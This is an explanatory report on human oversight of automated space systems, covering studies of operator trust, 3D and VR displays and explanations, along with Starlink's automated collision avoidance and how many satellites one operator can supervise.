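MACHINA is a US Space Force system that schedules a worldwide network of ground telescopes for tracking objects in orbit. Operators give it an objective, such as keeping track of a particular satellite, and it turns this into observation requests and works out which telescope should look where and when. For *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing* (2024), Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues interviewed seven or eight people (the paper's text and table differ) who were testing the system or expected to use it. The interviewees' experience ranged from nine months to 40 years.

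The interviewees wanted to see which telescopes were working, what each was doing, which objectives had produced a schedule, and how confident the system was in that schedule. One asked for a preview button that would play the schedule forward, because observations often failed for reasons that users could not see. In a group interview, four operators drew their ideal screen on a whiteboard. It had a timeline that showed successful past observations in green and missed ones in red, followed by planned observations. Clicking on an object would open details such as the weather at the telescope.

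Operators also wanted to decide which events should trigger an alert. Missed observations are routine, and the next scheduled one often makes up for them. An operator would therefore mark the few critical observations in advance, and the system would raise an alarm if it missed one of those. This is a practical way to avoid so many unimportant alarms that operators ignore them all.

Interviewees insisted that people keep control of priorities and final schedules. One said, "I don't want MACHINA generating priority itself", and another wanted a person to approve each schedule before it ran. They reasoned that people may know about political events or a change in the commander's intentions that the software does not know about. Fitzgerald and colleagues adapted a framework for trust between people, which covers ability, benevolence and integrity, by adding people's willingness to hand over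 the task. A more accurate scheduler would not necessarily change an operator's mind about priorities, because the objection is not about accuracy.

These interviews are good evidence of what experienced staff consider important, but weaker evidence of what would make them perform better, since people may ask for information they would not have time to read. Three of the interviewees were testing the software for its developers, and most of the others were future users. The demand for final approval is also easier to meet for telescopes than for satellites. MACHINA's telescopes are on the ground, so the wait for approval depends on people rather than orbits, and a poor schedule mostly leads to missed observations.

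### Three-dimensional views and virtual reality

Buchner tested whether three-dimensional (3D) views help people supervise a satellite. The standard display had text and flat graphs, like those in most control centres. A second display added a 3D view on an ordinary monitor, and a third put the viewer inside the scene with a virtual reality (VR) headset. All three contained the same information, and each participant was assigned to one of them.

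In the first experiment in *Impacts of 3D visualizations and virtual reality in display designs* (2025), 33 people watched a simulated satellite approach a dead one, fire its thrusters and begin to circle it. They could not intervene, and each completed seven trials of about eight minutes. Participants had to call out the fuel and battery levels at every 10 per cent step, and a call more than two seconds late counted as missed. An experimenter also interrupted them with questions, such as whether there would be enough fuel for the next burn.

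In the second experiment, 45 other people supervised a similar approach and chose one of three times for a burn. They could also switch on a light that improved the satellite's sensor but drained its battery, and they could abort the mission to avoid a collision. They earned up to a dollar per trial for good decisions and lost up to a dollar for bad ones. One to eight days later, they repeated the task, all with the standard display, so that Buchner could compare the three displays as training tools.

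| Measure | Watching (33 people) | Supervising (45 people) | Supervising with the standard display after training (same 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing current values | VR worse than the other two | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Understanding the situation | 3D screen and VR better than standard | No clear difference | VR training better than standard training |
| Predicting what comes next | 3D screen and VR better than standard | No clear difference | No clear difference |
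| Decisions in hard scenarios | No decisions to make | 3D screen and VR better than standard | 3D-screen training better than VR training |
| Workload | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The case for 3D views is reasonably good. In the first experiment, people with the 3D screen scored much higher than the standard group, by about 1.3 standard deviations on understanding and 1.2 on prediction. These gains did not recur in the second experiment, where 3D views instead improved the quality of decisions, and only in the hard scenarios, since nearly everyone did well in the easier ones. The displays in that experiment also did not clearly differ in how many missions succeeded or ended in collision. Participants with the flat graphs complained that they had to imagine the orbits in three dimensions.

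VR had no measurable advantage over the 3D screen during operations, and people wearing headsets missed more of the fuel and battery figures because these moved around the scene with the satellites. They did about as well as the others with the time to the next event, which stayed in a fixed place in their view. Designers can fix the problem by keeping other important numbers in a fixed place too, though too many would block the view that the headset is meant to provide.

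These experiments could have missed a modest benefit. A study with 11 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.25 standard deviations or larger. With 15 in each group, the threshold is about 1.1. "No clear difference" in the table therefore means that any difference was probably not very large.

Training is the more promising use for VR. People who had trained with the headset later understood the standard display better than people who had practised on it, by about 1.2 standard deviations, and rated it easier to use. However, better understanding did not lead to better decisions. In the hard scenarios, the VR group did no better than the standard group and worse than people trained on the 3D screen, which had the same buttons and alerts as the standard display. Buchner's training lasted one day, while training for complex satellite operations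 takes three months to a year. On this evidence, an owner choosing a training tool could reasonably start with the 3D screen, which needs no new hardware.

### Where people look

Buchner also analysed eye movements from the troop-movement experiment by Rindfuss and colleagues described earlier, in which participants supervised a system without knowing how often it was right. They could open a review screen with an ordinary picture on the left, a thermal picture in the middle and a readout showing whether the system had received all its data. When the system was wrong, at least one of the three contradicted it.

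Participants reviewed 6,527 of the 6,912 classifications (94 per cent). Their answers were right 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for the system alone, a gain of about 220 correct answers, or one for every 30 reviews. Giving people the evidence to check a system is therefore not enough if the evidence is hard to use or they look at only part of it.

People caught the system's mistakes more often when more of the three sources contradicted it. When only one source contradicted it, they did best if that source was the picture on the left. They also spent the most time on that picture and the least on the data readout. Buchner suggests that this could reflect the habit of reading from left to right, time pressure, or familiarity with ordinary pictures. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but it gives designers some reason to put the most important evidence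 where people look first and to train them to check the rest.

When the system wrongly reported troops, people who caught the error had looked for longer, because they had to search the whole picture to be sure it was empty. When it wrongly reported none, people who caught the error were quicker, because they could stop as soon as they saw a tank. The same difference applies to a satellite operator checking an alarm against raw telemetry. One abnormal reading may be enough to confirm a fault, but ruling one out means checking everything that could have caused the alarm. Displays could help by listing the readings that would have to be normal for the alarm to be false.

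Buchner concluded that gaze could explain people's decisions but could not fully explain their trust. The evidence on decisions comes mainly from direct comparisons of where and how long people looked. A statistical model that used gaze to predict whether a decision was right succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but always predicting "right" would have succeeded almost 79 per cent of the time. The gaze model for trust explained 28 per cent of the variation in people's ratings and only 5 per cent of the changes from one rating to the next.

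Participants' trust in the system was also only weakly correlated (0.25) with the number of recommendations they accepted. One reason may be that participants who rejected an answer because data were missing could still trust the system when its data were complete. This would be sensible, and a display that shows whether the data are complete lets operators make that distinction.

### Do explanations improve judgement?

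An explanation can make people trust a system more without helping them notice its mistakes. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 60 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. If the operator finds the right answer whenever they reject a wrong recommendation, they get 70 cases right.

In an invented example, an operator given fluent but uninformative explanations accepts 76 of the right recommendations and 18 of the wrong ones. Acceptance rises from 70 to 94, but the operator gets only 78 cases right, fewer than by accepting everything. With explanations that show the program's weak points, the operator accepts 72 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones. Acceptance rises only to 76, but the operator gets 88 cases right. An owner who measured only trust or acceptance would choose the fluent explanations, which lead to worse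 decisions.

Research gives reason to take this risk seriously. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people answered questions about short texts with help from a virtual agent that explained its answers. Explainability was associated with both trust (p < 0.0001) and performance (p = 0.01), with stronger statistical evidence for trust. Participants learned the correct answer after every question, which satellite operators rarely do, so they had an unusually good chance to notice when an explanation had misled them. Of the 20 papers on explanations covered in the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, several found higher trust and reliance. Others found that explanations slowed people down, added mental effort or left trust unchanged.

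The troop experiment suggests that the same problem may arise there. Its system explained itself in either terse or natural language, and each style came in a more reliable and a less reliable version, so the style did not indicate whether the system was right. Yet style was among the ten most useful predictors in Buchner's model of trust. The model was weak, so this is only tentative evidence, but an operator whose trust depends on the wording of an explanation is not matching that trust to the system's reliability.

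Some information does seem to improve calibration. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) compared explanations of a program's advice with information about the task itself. Both groups agreed with the final decisions equally often and found the work equally demanding. But people who saw the task's context were less likely to rely on the program when they should not have, and were better at identifying the conditions in which it failed. For a satellite, this context might include the lighting, the distance to the target and whether the star tracker is working. These facts are often easier to obtain than a faithful account of a neural network's reasoning, and they help an operator decide whether the network can handle the situation.

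Explanations may be most useful when the evidence is unclear. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, people diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI system. They did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but more detailed explanations were particularly effective at improving their performance in those cases. A screen could therefore offer a short reason for routine actions and more detail when the software is unsure.

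*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared how types of explanation affected performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a spaceflight simulator where the situation kept changing. Measuring all of these in one experiment is a sound approach because it can distinguish an explanation that people like from one that helps them.

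### Students, short tasks and working operators

Most participants in Buchner's experiments were young adults, with a median age of 25 in the first experiment and about 23 in the second and in the troop experiment. The first two experiments recruited people from around a university campus, some of whom knew little about orbits. A 3D view may help such people more than it would help an operator who has read flat graphs for ten years. Buchner cites an air traffic control study in which 3D views improved everyone's situation awareness, but people with long experience rated them lower.

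Experience also affects how people respond to AI. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students were more willing to use an AI system than working controllers, and expected it to affect their work more. Tests on students may therefore overestimate how readily operators will accept a new system and underestimate how much explanation they will demand.

The tasks were short as well as simple. Buchner's simulations ran 15 times faster than real time, so an eight-minute trial covered two hours of flight. Participants had little time to get bored or tired, as an operator might when watching a healthy satellite for a whole shift. They also had little time to learn how a system tends to behave, and months of experience could either correct their trust or make them complacent.

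Buchner notes that the supervision task also left out faults and limits on communication. Participants could watch the satellite for the whole approach, but an operator of a satellite in low orbit may have eight minutes of contact to find out what it did during the past 90 minutes, decide whether that was reasonable and send any new commands. A live 3D view may be less useful for this than a timeline of events since the last pass, with interventions and unusual readings marked. Researchers could compare the two displays by replaying recorded passes to working operators, with known faults hidden in some of the recordings.

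## How collision avoidance became automatic

A satellite avoids a collision by changing its orbit slightly, usually hours before it would pass too close to another object. At NASA and ESA, people still review each serious case before the satellite moves. SpaceX's Starlink satellites manoeuvre automatically, and they now do so more than a thousand times a day. Software took over because a large fleet produces far more warnings than people can check. It works well for avoiding debris, which follows a predictable path, but less well for avoiding other owners' satellites, which may change course without notice.

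### From tracking data to a warning

Radars and telescopes on the ground measure the positions of satellites and debris, and software predicts each object's path for the next few days. An ephemeris is a list of these predicted positions. It should come with a covariance, a set of numbers that describes how uncertain each position is.

The US Space Force's 19th Space Defense Squadron compares the predicted paths every eight hours, including any that satellite owners upload to its website, Space-Track.org. If it finds a conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects, it warns the owner. The owner estimates the probability of collision and decides whether to act. To move the satellite, the owner plans a burn, checks that the new path causes no other conjunction, and publishes the new path so that others can update their predictions.

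With early warning, a satellite can avoid a collision with a much smaller burn. Speeding up or slowing down changes how long a satellite takes to complete an orbit, so it drifts further from its old predicted position with every circuit. After several hours, the shift is roughly three times the change in speed multiplied by the elapsed time. Changing speed by 3 centimetres a second three hours ahead therefore moves the satellite about 1 km, while the same burn half an hour ahead moves it only about 100 metres.

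The predictions are imperfect. D'Amico, writing for the Hoover Institution in 2025, lists gaps in how accurately and continuously trackers follow objects, in how analysts calculate orbits, and in what scientists know about the Sun's effect on the atmosphere. That last gap matters because denser air slows low satellites more, as it did Swift.

The US Department of Commerce is building a civilian warning service, the Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS). *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (Oktenli, 2026) reports that in August 2026 TraCSS had 70 pilot users with more than 11,345 satellites, as well as accounts for ten national governments. In July 2025, the space industry warned that reduced support for TraCSS would endanger commercial and government satellites, according to Thubron's *SpaceX says a near-collision with Chinese satellite shows how crowded orbit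 has become*.

The European Union runs its own warning service. *Advancing Concepts for Global SSA Coordination* (2025), a US Commerce Department paper on cooperation between such services, notes that each uses different data and algorithms, so their results will differ somewhat. An owner who receives two different collision probabilities for the same conjunction has to decide which one to believe.

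### What the probability depends on

The probability of collision is the estimated chance that a conjunction ends in impact, given the uncertainty in both objects' positions. Objects that cross at several kilometres a second pass each other in a fraction of a second, so analysts can treat their relative motion as a straight line. They then need to consider only the plane at right angles to that line. If the uncertainty is the same in every direction within the plane, the probability is approximately

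P ≈ (R² ÷ 2σ²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²)

Here d is the predicted miss distance and R is the combined radius of the two objects, each treated as a sphere. The standard deviation of the error in their relative position is σ, so a larger σ means that position is known less precisely. The formula multiplies the area in which the objects would touch by the likelihood, per unit of area, that the prediction is wrong by exactly the miss distance. It works when R is much smaller than σ.

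The table applies the formula to two objects with a combined radius of 10 metres and a predicted miss distance of 200 metres. The two thresholds are the usual industry standard and the one that Starlink uses.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Probability of collision | Above 1 in 10,000? | Above 3 in 10 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1 in 8.6 million | No | No |
| 50 m | 1 in 149,000 | No | Yes |
| 100 m | 1 in 1,480 | Yes | Yes |
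| 1,000 m | 1 in 20,400 | No | Yes |
| 15,000 m | 1 in 4.5 million | No | No |

The same predicted miss distance can carry a serious or negligible risk, depending on σ, the uncertainty in the objects' relative position. The collision probability is highest when σ is about 0.7 times the miss distance. A low probability means the objects will almost certainly miss if tracking is excellent, but if tracking is very poor, it means only that they could be almost anywhere, and the owner should look for better data before relaxing. On 10 February 2009, a working communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a dead Russian one, Cosmos 2251, although a public forecast had them passing about 580 metres apart.

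A covariance that understates the uncertainty is more dangerous than one that states it accurately. Suppose the true uncertainty is 100 metres but the other owner reports figures that imply 40. The calculated collision probability is then 1 in 8.6 million instead of 1 in 1,480, which is almost 6,000 times too low and below both thresholds. In a filing to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses its satellites, SpaceX (2026) complained of "overly optimistic covariances" from other owners. Some had also uploaded physically implausible paths, for example showing a satellite in a stable circular orbit as falling back to Earth.

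A stricter probability threshold offers limited protection against inaccurate covariances. A distance rule can help because it does not depend on the stated uncertainty, and Starlink uses both. Neither rule helps if the predicted path is wrong, and the standard calculation assumes that neither object will manoeuvre before they meet.

### Review by people

NASA screens for close approaches that deserve attention, then analysts assess the risk of each before anyone plans a manoeuvre. At ESA, a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 typically prompts several teams to prepare one. Oktenli stresses that crossing the threshold starts this work but does not commit them to a burn. The teams can still stop if new tracking lowers the probability, or consider how much fuel is left and whether the other satellite will move.

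Owners can ask for warnings at lower collision probabilities than they would act on. According to NASA, they often choose a level between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. If the other object is a working satellite, the two owners usually coordinate by phone or email.

Coordination between operators can break down. In September 2019 ESA moved Aeolus, a satellite that measured winds, out of the way of a Starlink satellite. ESA and SpaceX had exchanged emails some days earlier, when the estimated probability of a collision was about 1 in 50,000, and agreed that neither needed to move. Later tracking raised the estimate to about 1 in 600. SpaceX said that a bug in its paging system had kept its on-call operator from seeing the later messages.

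The number of warnings is a bigger problem than the occasional missed message. In SpaceNews, an executive at a collision-avoidance company wrote that the company tracked more than 60,000 alerts a week for a constellation of around 100 satellites. The company sells an alternative to manual review, and many alerts are updates about the same conjunctions. Even so, spending one minute on each alert would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time jobs.

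### Starlink's automatic system

According to an article in The Space Review on Starlink's encounters with the Chinese space station, the satellites receive conjunction data from the US military, then evaluate the risk and plan avoidance manoeuvres without human input. People remain on the loop as supervisors.

A Starlink satellite moves when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, a threshold about 333 times stricter than the industry standard of 1 in 10,000. It may also move because of the predicted miss distance. According to SpaceX's filing, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, of which the first generation made 65,137 and the second 142,015. That is an annual rate of about 36 for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation satellite.

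Over 182 days, this comes to about 1,140 manoeuvres a day, or one every 76 seconds. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take about 570 staff-hours a day, the work of about 100 full-time employees. The actual workload would be higher, because people would also have to review warnings that turned out not to need a manoeuvre.

The number of avoidance manoeuvres is growing quickly. Starlink satellites made nearly 50,000 in the first half of 2024, according to SpaceNews, and 148,696 in the six months to November 2025, according to Alta Grove's *SpaceX*. The latest six-month total is 39 per cent higher again. SpaceX has tightened its threshold for manoeuvring over the years, which explains some of the longer-term growth, but it was already using 3 in 10 million in the six months to November 2025. Most of the rise since then is probably due to more satellites, both SpaceX's and other owners'.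 A single Chinese satellite, Tiantie Keji, accounted for 1,809 manoeuvres, about ten a day.

### Why a large fleet needs a stricter threshold

A collision probability threshold of 1 in 10,000 is reasonable for an owner with one satellite. If that satellite had 40 conjunctions a year, each just under the threshold, its owner could ignore them all and expect a collision about once in 250 years.

The same tolerance would be far too risky for Starlink. If each of its 207,152 conjunctions had a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 and the satellites did not maneuver, SpaceX should expect about 21 collisions across the fleet in six months. At the stricter threshold of 3 in 10 million, the expected number is 0.06, or about one collision every eight years.

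The figure of 21 expected collisions is an upper limit, since most of the conjunctions that a 1-in-10,000 rule would ignore must have been less risky than that. SpaceX does not give the probability of each. If conjunctions become ten times as common whenever the collision probability falls tenfold, the average probability between the two thresholds would be about 1.7 in a million, and ignoring those conjunctions would lead to about 0.4 expected collisions in six months. One collision every year and a half would still be intolerable, partly because the debris would threaten everyone else at that height.

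With a strict threshold, almost every manoeuvre turns out to be unnecessary. If every conjunction had a collision probability of 3 in 10 million, satellites would have to manoeuvre about 3.3 million times to prevent one collision. If people spent half an hour reviewing each manoeuvre, that would take 1.7 million hours, compared with 5,000 hours at a probability of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX can be this cautious only because software does the work and each burn is small.

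### Near misses with satellites that move

Software can avoid a satellite only if it knows where that satellite is going. SpaceX described an example in a note on 6 October 2026, which the French site Tesla Mag summarises. On 1 October 2025 a Starlink satellite was due to pass about 9 km from another satellite. The other satellite manoeuvred four and a half hours before the encounter, which cut the predicted distance to 57 metres. SpaceX's own tracking detected the change in less than an hour, and the Starlink satellite moved to pass at 1 km.

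In August 2026 another Starlink satellite received an updated warning only 30 minutes before a close approach, too late to fire its thrusters. It turned its body and solar panels edge-on to make itself a smaller target, and the two spacecraft passed 134 metres apart. Turning edge-on lowers the collision probability, which is proportional to R² in the formula above, but cannot increase the distance between the spacecraft. SpaceX said the close approach would not have happened if the other spacecraft's owner had announced its manoeuvre.

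The first case shows the value of fast tracking. Military screening runs every eight hours, so with four and a half hours left there was only a 56 per cent chance that another screening would start in time, even if radars had already caught the manoeuvre. SpaceX instead used Stargaze, which uses its satellites' star trackers to watch other objects. Tesla Mag puts the number of trackers at more than 31,000. ISPreview's *Broadband Satellite ISP Starlink Prep Free Stargaze Data to Avoid Space Collisions* (2026) reported in January that SpaceX was about to offer the data free to other satellite owners.

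Stargaze also misses some manoeuvring satellites. Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice-president in charge of Starlink, said in October that it detects about 90 per cent of those that cross Starlink's orbits, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceX chiede agli operatori di condividere i dati dei satelliti*. SpaceX also counted about 164,000 approaches in six months that came less than four hours after an unannounced manoeuvre. Most were presumably harmless, and SpaceX acknowledged that not all were dangerous, but it said Starlink would have lacked the information to respond if one of those manoeuvres had created a collision risk.

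Starlink satellites encountered about 650 manoeuvring satellites belonging to others in 2026, and only about half of those shared their ephemerides. These figures are not neutral evidence, because they come from SpaceX's own tracking and the company wants other owners to share their plans, but its complaint is plausible. Digi24's *SpaceX critică operatorii care lansează sateliți, dar nu le dezvăluie traiectoria* reports that some owners fear giving away confidential information and others cannot get their government's permission. Nicolls's chart showed mostly Chinese and Russian satellites, with some from the United States, Europe and Japan.

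### Disputes over who should have warned whom

On 12 December 2025 a satellite passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at a height of 560 km. It was one of nine that the Chinese company CAS Space had launched three days earlier. Nicolls wrote that, as far as SpaceX knew, nobody had coordinated the launch with owners of satellites already in orbit. CAS Space replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known satellites and debris, and that the incident, if confirmed, came nearly 48 hours after the satellites had separated from the rocket, long after its mission had ended. Jonathan McDowell called this response reasonable, according to Thubron.

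Both accounts could be true. SpaceX's filing describes a gap of one day to several weeks between the end of launch screening and the start of military screening, which begins once the military has catalogued the new satellites. During that gap, the launch company may consider its job finished even though no one else has a reliable path for the satellites. SpaceX reduces the risk by releasing its own satellites at about 300 km, where few others operate, and by uploading their paths within hours.

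SpaceX has a similar dispute with Amazon, which is building a rival constellation. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX, Amazon Clash on Satellite Collision Risks* (2026) reports that SpaceX accused Amazon of releasing satellites above the 400 km the FCC had permitted and of sharing too little information about their positions. SpaceX said Starlink satellites had to make 30 avoidance manoeuvres within hours of a launch on 12 February 2026. Amazon answered that it had broken no rule, that SpaceX had caused the congestion by lowering its own satellites, and that SpaceX had itself launched Amazon satellites to 460 km. But it agreed to release satellites lower, starting with its fourth launch on the European Ariane rocket. On-board software could not have settled the dispute, because lowering the release height can take months or a year to arrange.

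### Who moves

If only one of the two objects can manoeuvre, it has to move. There is no general rule for which of two working satellites should move, and no treaty requires owners to share positions or coordinate. In *SpaceX and OneWeb satellites didn't have a close call in space after all* (2021), Gohd noted that no national or global body could order either company to move. In an older article in The Space Review, Steph Earle of the US Federal Aviation Administration argued that the two owners should work out the most efficient solution themselves, because a strict rule might make the wrong satellite spend fuel.

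Automation makes agreement between operators more important, because two satellites that both dodge could move into each other's path. To avoid this, NASA and SpaceX agreed in 2021 that Starlink satellites would move out of the way of NASA's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). Just over a year later, NASA appeared to think such one-off agreements were not enough.

SpaceX applies a similar default to most other owners and says it will move when it cannot reach them. Outside its special agreements, other satellites moved for Starlink fewer than 20 times in the six months covered by its filing. A default is less useful if the other owner does not rely on it. China complained to the United Nations in 2021 that Starlink satellites had twice come close to its space station, and the station manoeuvred both times. According to Nicolls, coordination with the station has since improved.

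For satellites that pass through the altitudes where Starlink operates, SpaceX divides responsibility for avoiding a collision by time. The other satellite has the first chance to move, well before the encounter. Closer to the encounter, responsibility passes to Starlink, which can still act if the other satellite has not moved far enough or at all. The two owners don't have to discuss every conjunction, and the arrangement still works if either owner fails to act. It fails if the other satellite manoeuvres again after Starlink has taken over, unless Starlink learns about it in time.

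Owners who want to coordinate may not know whom to call. In comments on the planned US traffic service, the satellite-servicing company Astroscale (2023) asked for public, round-the-clock contact details for every owner. It also suggested that owners state how much notice they want before an avoidance manoeuvre, for example 48 hours, which is far longer than the four and a half hours and the 30 minutes in SpaceX's two cases. Some owners prefer not to deal with a private company, and Alta Grove reports that the UN's space office has acted as a go-between in several conjunctions.

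NASA has also worked on replacing the calls and emails. In its Starling 1.5 experiment, it set out to demonstrate manoeuvres between a group of its own small satellites and Starlink, both of which can manoeuvre autonomously.

### Does a probability give permission to move?

Oktenli argues that a collision probability alone should not be enough to authorise a manoeuvre. The probability is an estimate that depends on predicted paths, assumed sizes and the quality of tracking. Two conjunctions with the same probability may deserve different responses if one involves old data, a crewed spacecraft or a satellite with little fuel left. Software that fires the thrusters whenever the probability exceeds a threshold ignores those differences.

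A manoeuvre also makes other owners' forecasts wrong until they receive the new path. Starlink currently makes about 380 manoeuvres between one military screening and the next. SpaceX publishes updated paths every hour, which limits the problem for owners who use them. But if several large fleets reacted to one another by rigid rules, one satellite's manoeuvre could prompt another's and create new conjunctions. Oktenli considers such a chain possible but not inevitable.

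Oktenli would let software make small, reversible adjustments within limits that people have approved beforehand, because requiring a person to approve each one could itself be dangerous at this scale. Large changes of orbit, manoeuvres near protected regions and cases where another owner's intentions are unclear would need stronger evidence, coordination or a person's fresh approval. The software's authority should also shrink when data are old, models disagree or communication fails, and time pressure alone should not expand it.

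A preset policy is arguably itself a human authorisation. People at SpaceX chose the threshold, accepted the extra manoeuvres it would require and reported both to the regulator. They also had time to think, unlike an operator who learns of a conjunction four hours ahead. Someone who had to approve a burn every 76 seconds would soon be approving them without exercising any judgement.

This reply is largely right, and Oktenli's proposal relies on it, since limits approved in advance are also a preset policy. The remaining disagreement is whether the people who set the policy understood how much authority they were granting. Choosing a threshold for good data does not settle what a satellite should do when another owner's covariance is implausibly small. Oktenli warns that such choices can be hidden in code and configuration written months or years earlier. Hitomi's thruster settings were equally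 easy to overlook.

Reducing the software's authority when data are poor may put a satellite at risk by keeping it on its current path. Designers therefore need a safe response for such cases. Turning edge-on, as the Starlink satellite did in August 2026, uses no propellant, is easy to reverse and hardly changes the satellite's path. Starlink used it because there was no time for a burn, but designers could also use it when the evidence is too weak to justify one.

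### What people still do

In most small fleets, people still assess conjunctions and approve manoeuvres. At SpaceX, people chose the threshold and supervise a system that applies it. During the six months covered by the filing, they coordinated with other owners hundreds of times. That is far fewer times than the satellites manoeuvred, but these contacts can settle how the owners will handle thousands of later conjunctions. SpaceX staff also look for ways to reach owners who have listed no contact details.

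Satellite owners make some of the most effective decisions about avoiding collisions long before any conjunction. Alta Grove reports that SpaceX planned to lower about 4,400 satellites from 550 km to 480 km during 2026. A failed satellite falls out of orbit sooner at the lower altitude, so it is a hazard for less time. Owners also decide whether to share their plans, and sharing them would help collision avoidance software more than a stricter threshold would.

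People are hardest to replace when another satellite comes close on purpose. In October 2026 the Russian military satellite Cosmos 2612 spent more than two weeks approaching ICEYE-X36, a US-registered radar satellite from a company that supplies images to Ukraine, according to Defense News' *‘The West can’t stop me’* (2026). Cosmos 2612 closed from more than 200 miles to about 3 miles on 15 and 16 October, then followed ICEYE-X36, coming as close as a third of a mile. McDowell believes this was the first rendezvous in low orbit between two active satellites that one of the owners had not approved.

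The usual collision probability formula does not fit a satellite that shadows another, because it assumes that two objects pass at high speed and do not change course. The shadowing satellite moves slowly relative to its target and could follow if the target moved away. The target's owner would have to decide whether to move it, which would use fuel, interrupt its work and might not shake off the pursuer, or to keep it in place and leave the response to diplomats. In this case, the United States accused Russia at the United Nations of deliberately dangerous manoeuvring.

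## How many satellites one operator can supervise

When software avoids collisions and handles ordinary faults, each satellite needs less attention, so one operator can supervise more of them. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one person can supervise the fan-out. For satellites, it has ranged from less than one to perhaps a couple of hundred. It depends mainly on how long each satellite can run unattended, how quickly a person can fix a problem, and how many satellites need help at once.

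### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a user can ignore it before its performance drops too far. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the usual formula for fan-out (FO):

FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

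NT is the neglect time and IT is the interaction time, the time a person needs to bring the machine back to an acceptable state. If each satellite needs half an hour of attention in every 200 hours, NT is 199.5 hours and IT is 0.5 hours, so one person could in theory supervise 400 satellites.

This is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the satellites are alike and independent, that their problems never overlap, and that the operator notices each one immediately. In practice, problems arrive at random and form a queue. An operator with 280 satellites is busy 70 per cent of the time, and if each problem takes exactly half an hour, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 35 minutes. With 380 satellites the average wait is 4.75 hours, and with 400 the queue keeps growing. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they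 were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, so 280 is a more realistic limit than 400.

Unnoticed problems can cause longer delays than queues for the operator's attention. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, with one of four levels of software support. On average, a drone that needed help waited 264 seconds when its operator had not noticed the problem, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The cut was smallest with software that acted by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Another level of software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, and people became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the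 drones. Only three people used each level, so the percentages are rough.

The same effect can be much larger for satellites. Planet, a US company that photographs the Earth's whole land surface daily, took days to discover some simple, easily fixed faults on its small Dove satellites, according to *Closing the Satellite Operations Loop with Automation via Autobot* (Choi, 2019). A few people were managing so many satellites that they sometimes found faults only by chance.

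Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into monitoring the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two of these four steps take longer as the number of robots grows, so fan-out rises more slowly than the formula suggests. In their experiments, people guided simulated robots through mazes. Average fan-out was 1.5 with robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 with robots that could plan a path around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, fan-out for the planning robots reached 9.1. A fan-out figure therefore applies only to the machine and task for which it was measured.

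Trust affects fan-out too. Olsen and Wood first measured how long each robot could run by itself, but this overestimated how long users left it alone. Users often stepped in early, sometimes because they saw a dead end ahead and sometimes because they doubted the robot. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can manage by itself from how long the person thinks it can. They found that fan-out falls further below its potential as the gap between these two times grows.

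In the satellite example, an operator who checks each satellite for half an hour every 50 hours can supervise only 100 of them, a quarter of the theoretical 400. An operator who leaves each one for 400 hours could nominally supervise 800, but many of the satellites would work badly about half the time. How well operators calibrate their trust therefore affects both how many of them an owner needs and how safely they work.

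Some tasks avoid the limit because one action applies to many machines. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in some swarm tasks, extra robots keep helping however many are added. Similarly, sending one command or software update to a whole fleet takes an operator about as much thought for 400 satellites as for 40.

### Staffing for the average and for the worst day

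If each of 4,000 satellites needs half an hour of an operator's time every 200 hours, the fleet produces ten hours of work every hour. That would occupy ten operators constantly, or 15 operators for no more than 70 per cent of their time. *Impact of Launch Cadence on the Automation & Economics of Constellation Operations* (Pizzuto and Ziegler, 2024) assumes that filling one post round the clock takes at least 5.4 full-time employees. At that rate, 15 posts need 81 people, or one for every 49 satellites. This is about an eighth of the 400 that the formula gives, because it allows for idle time and round-the-clock staffing.

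Suppose a faulty software update or a solar storm disables 5 per cent of the fleet. If each of the 200 satellites needs half an hour of an operator's time, this creates 100 hours of work. The 15 operators on duty have only about five hours of spare time between them in each hour, so they would need about 20 hours to catch up. Clearing the work in two hours would take 50 extra operators, who would have almost nothing to do on an ordinary day.

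An owner can plan for such a day without employing all 50. If the satellites can survive in safe mode for several days, a 20-hour recovery may be acceptable. The faults also probably share a cause. If two operators spend five hours finding it, and a tested script then lets an operator repair each satellite in three minutes, the work falls from 100 operator-hours to 20, and the shift could finish in about seven hours. But a new fault could just as easily take longer than half an hour per satellite, and the operators still have to reach all 200 through the available ground stations.

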